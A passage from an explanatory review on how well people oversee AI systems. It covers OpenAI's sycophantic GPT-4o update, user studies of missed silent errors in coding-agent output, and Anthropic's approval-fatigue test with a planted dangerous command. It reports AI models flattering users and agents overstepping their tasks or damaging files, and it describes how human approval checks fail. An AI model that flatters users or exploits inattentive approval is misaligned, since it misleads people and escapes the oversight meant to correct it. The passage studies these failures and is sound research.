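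The dates are evidence against this explanation. The fault became obvious within about three days, when most users had had the new version for only a weekend. The expert testers may well have spent longer with it. The number of people using it certainly grew on release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and with that many people, someone is likely to notice a fault quickly even if each person is unlikely to. Users also asked different questions from the testers. OpenAI acknowledges that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where constant validation can do particular harm.

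The evaluations that OpenAI required before release also did not track sycophancy. The A/B tests recorded what users liked, and many people like being agreed with, so a longer or larger A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Training and A/B testing therefore both relied on user approval, which can favor sycophancy. A modest set of prompts that plainly called for disagreement could have exposed the flattery without testers having to use the model for long.

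The expert testers did notice that something was slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh their vague unease against good metrics, and it now says it should have paid closer attention to the unease. In signal detection terms, there was some evidence of a flaw, but the company's criterion for delaying a release was too high. The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it doesn't say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about a version that turned out to be fine. Without that false-alarm rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much weight the testers' unease deserved.

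One case can't separate the effects of time, numbers, questions and measures. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning people to use a flattering or a plainer version of a model for several weeks, and asking them the same questions on the first and last days. If only the later answers favoured the plainer version, that would show that length of exposure matters for this kind of defect.

### Checking after success and after failure

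Everyday users see a lot of AI output, but much of it is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful checking. One said they checked a system's work at first, then decided to "let it do it" once it had done well. Another had become less careful until an AI system cited a nonexistent article, which "snapped me out of it". Because these are people's recollections of their own inattention, the researchers followed up with an experiment.

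In one experiment, 36 people each asked a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs, to complete six short Python tasks. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two contained an obvious error that made the supplied checks fail, and two contained a silent error that the checks did not catch. Participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee a correct program, and they could read, test and change the code. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a recorded outcome. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix one, they rated their certainty at four or five out of five.

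These participants did some checking beyond what the study required in 65 of the 71 tasks, but much of it could not have exposed the error. For example, one program kept a running bill but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance should have been zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the error but did not recognise what it meant.

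Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. This is only weak evidence that checking for longer helps people find errors, since people who find an error also need time to repair it and test the repair.

After an obvious failure, participants fixed the silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in only one of 11 when one correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that failure makes people check more closely again, and that a single success may be enough to end this effect.

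The result of one in 11 calls for caution because it comes from just six people, who may have been weaker programmers, although it held after adjusting for task difficulty. It also doesn't fit neatly with the explanation that an obvious failure made people more careful for a while and the effect then wore off. If so, participants should have returned to fixing about 39% of silent errors, as they did before an obvious failure, but they fixed only 9%. Across the whole experiment, they did no better after an obvious failure (40%) than before one.

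Participants fixed 28% of silent errors in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second. Between the halves, they saw the results of their first three tasks, and one participant said afterwards that the results had made them suspect a trap. Because everyone saw their results, some of the gain could have come from practice rather than the feedback. General experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17% of silent errors and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people.

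### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents also run commands, install software and delete files, and many ask for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of these requests. The company warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

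Careful users can have a high approval rate. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they are willing to say no. But people can reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, which is seldom a reason to refuse a routine command.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

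Either fading attention or the prevalence effect would produce this decline, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate that could help to distinguish them. Selection may also have contributed, because people who approve everything quickly get through more requests and so may have been overrepresented among those who met the dangerous command late. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random, which would have prevented this. The testers were not risking their own code, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most human approvals with an automated check. Even so, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early in a session, so long sessions can't be the main reason oversight failed here, though they may make it worse.

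Part of the reason may be that the requests show too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that AI agents had caused with people's files, and found that human review had played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave users too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. More time with the request would not help, just as it does not help an evaluator who lacks a crucial fact. Because the reports cover only cases that went wrong, they can't show how often approval leads to harm.

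People who are careful in one kind of checking are not always careful in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which was not significantly higher. The most common type was access to the internet or outside services, but 21% of developers often approved access to passwords or other sensitive files without close review.

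Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who did not). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers whose work generates many requests may also be more likely to learn of the dangers. The survey relies on self-reports, and people who have read about such incidents may be more willing to admit that they don't review actions closely. In either case, knowing about the risk in general did not seem to make people look more closely.

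Even a deliberate approval can be hard to interpret. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked fewer such actions than case-by-case approval did.

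Agent developers have reached similar conclusions. In responses to a US government consultation in 2026, Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a central weakness of human oversight, and Microsoft argued that agents should refer only uncertain or high-impact actions to people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* raises the longer-term concern that careless approvals may shape the training of later systems, as mistaken ratings do in RLHF.

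### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users of coding agents approve fewer actions one by one. In a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, as reported by the technology news site The Decoder, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

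These figures fit the idea that people learn to supervise differently, watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong. But some of the rise in interruptions may come from users turning off approvals, because they then have to interrupt the agent to stop it, when before they could refuse an action. Experienced users may also set more ambitious tasks, in which more can go wrong, and people who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who gave up after ten. The figures don't show whether the interruptions were justified or how many faults went unnoticed.

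*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that users frequently interrupted Claude Code and more often corrected it after it had finished a turn. They did so even when they had the agent write all the code. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users largely had to notice for themselves when the work had gone wrong.

People usually step in because the work is going in the wrong direction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A misunderstood task tends to show in the result, while a dangerous command can do damage before anyone sees an effect. More frequent interruptions are therefore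 poor evidence that experienced users would catch the kind of command Anthropic planted.
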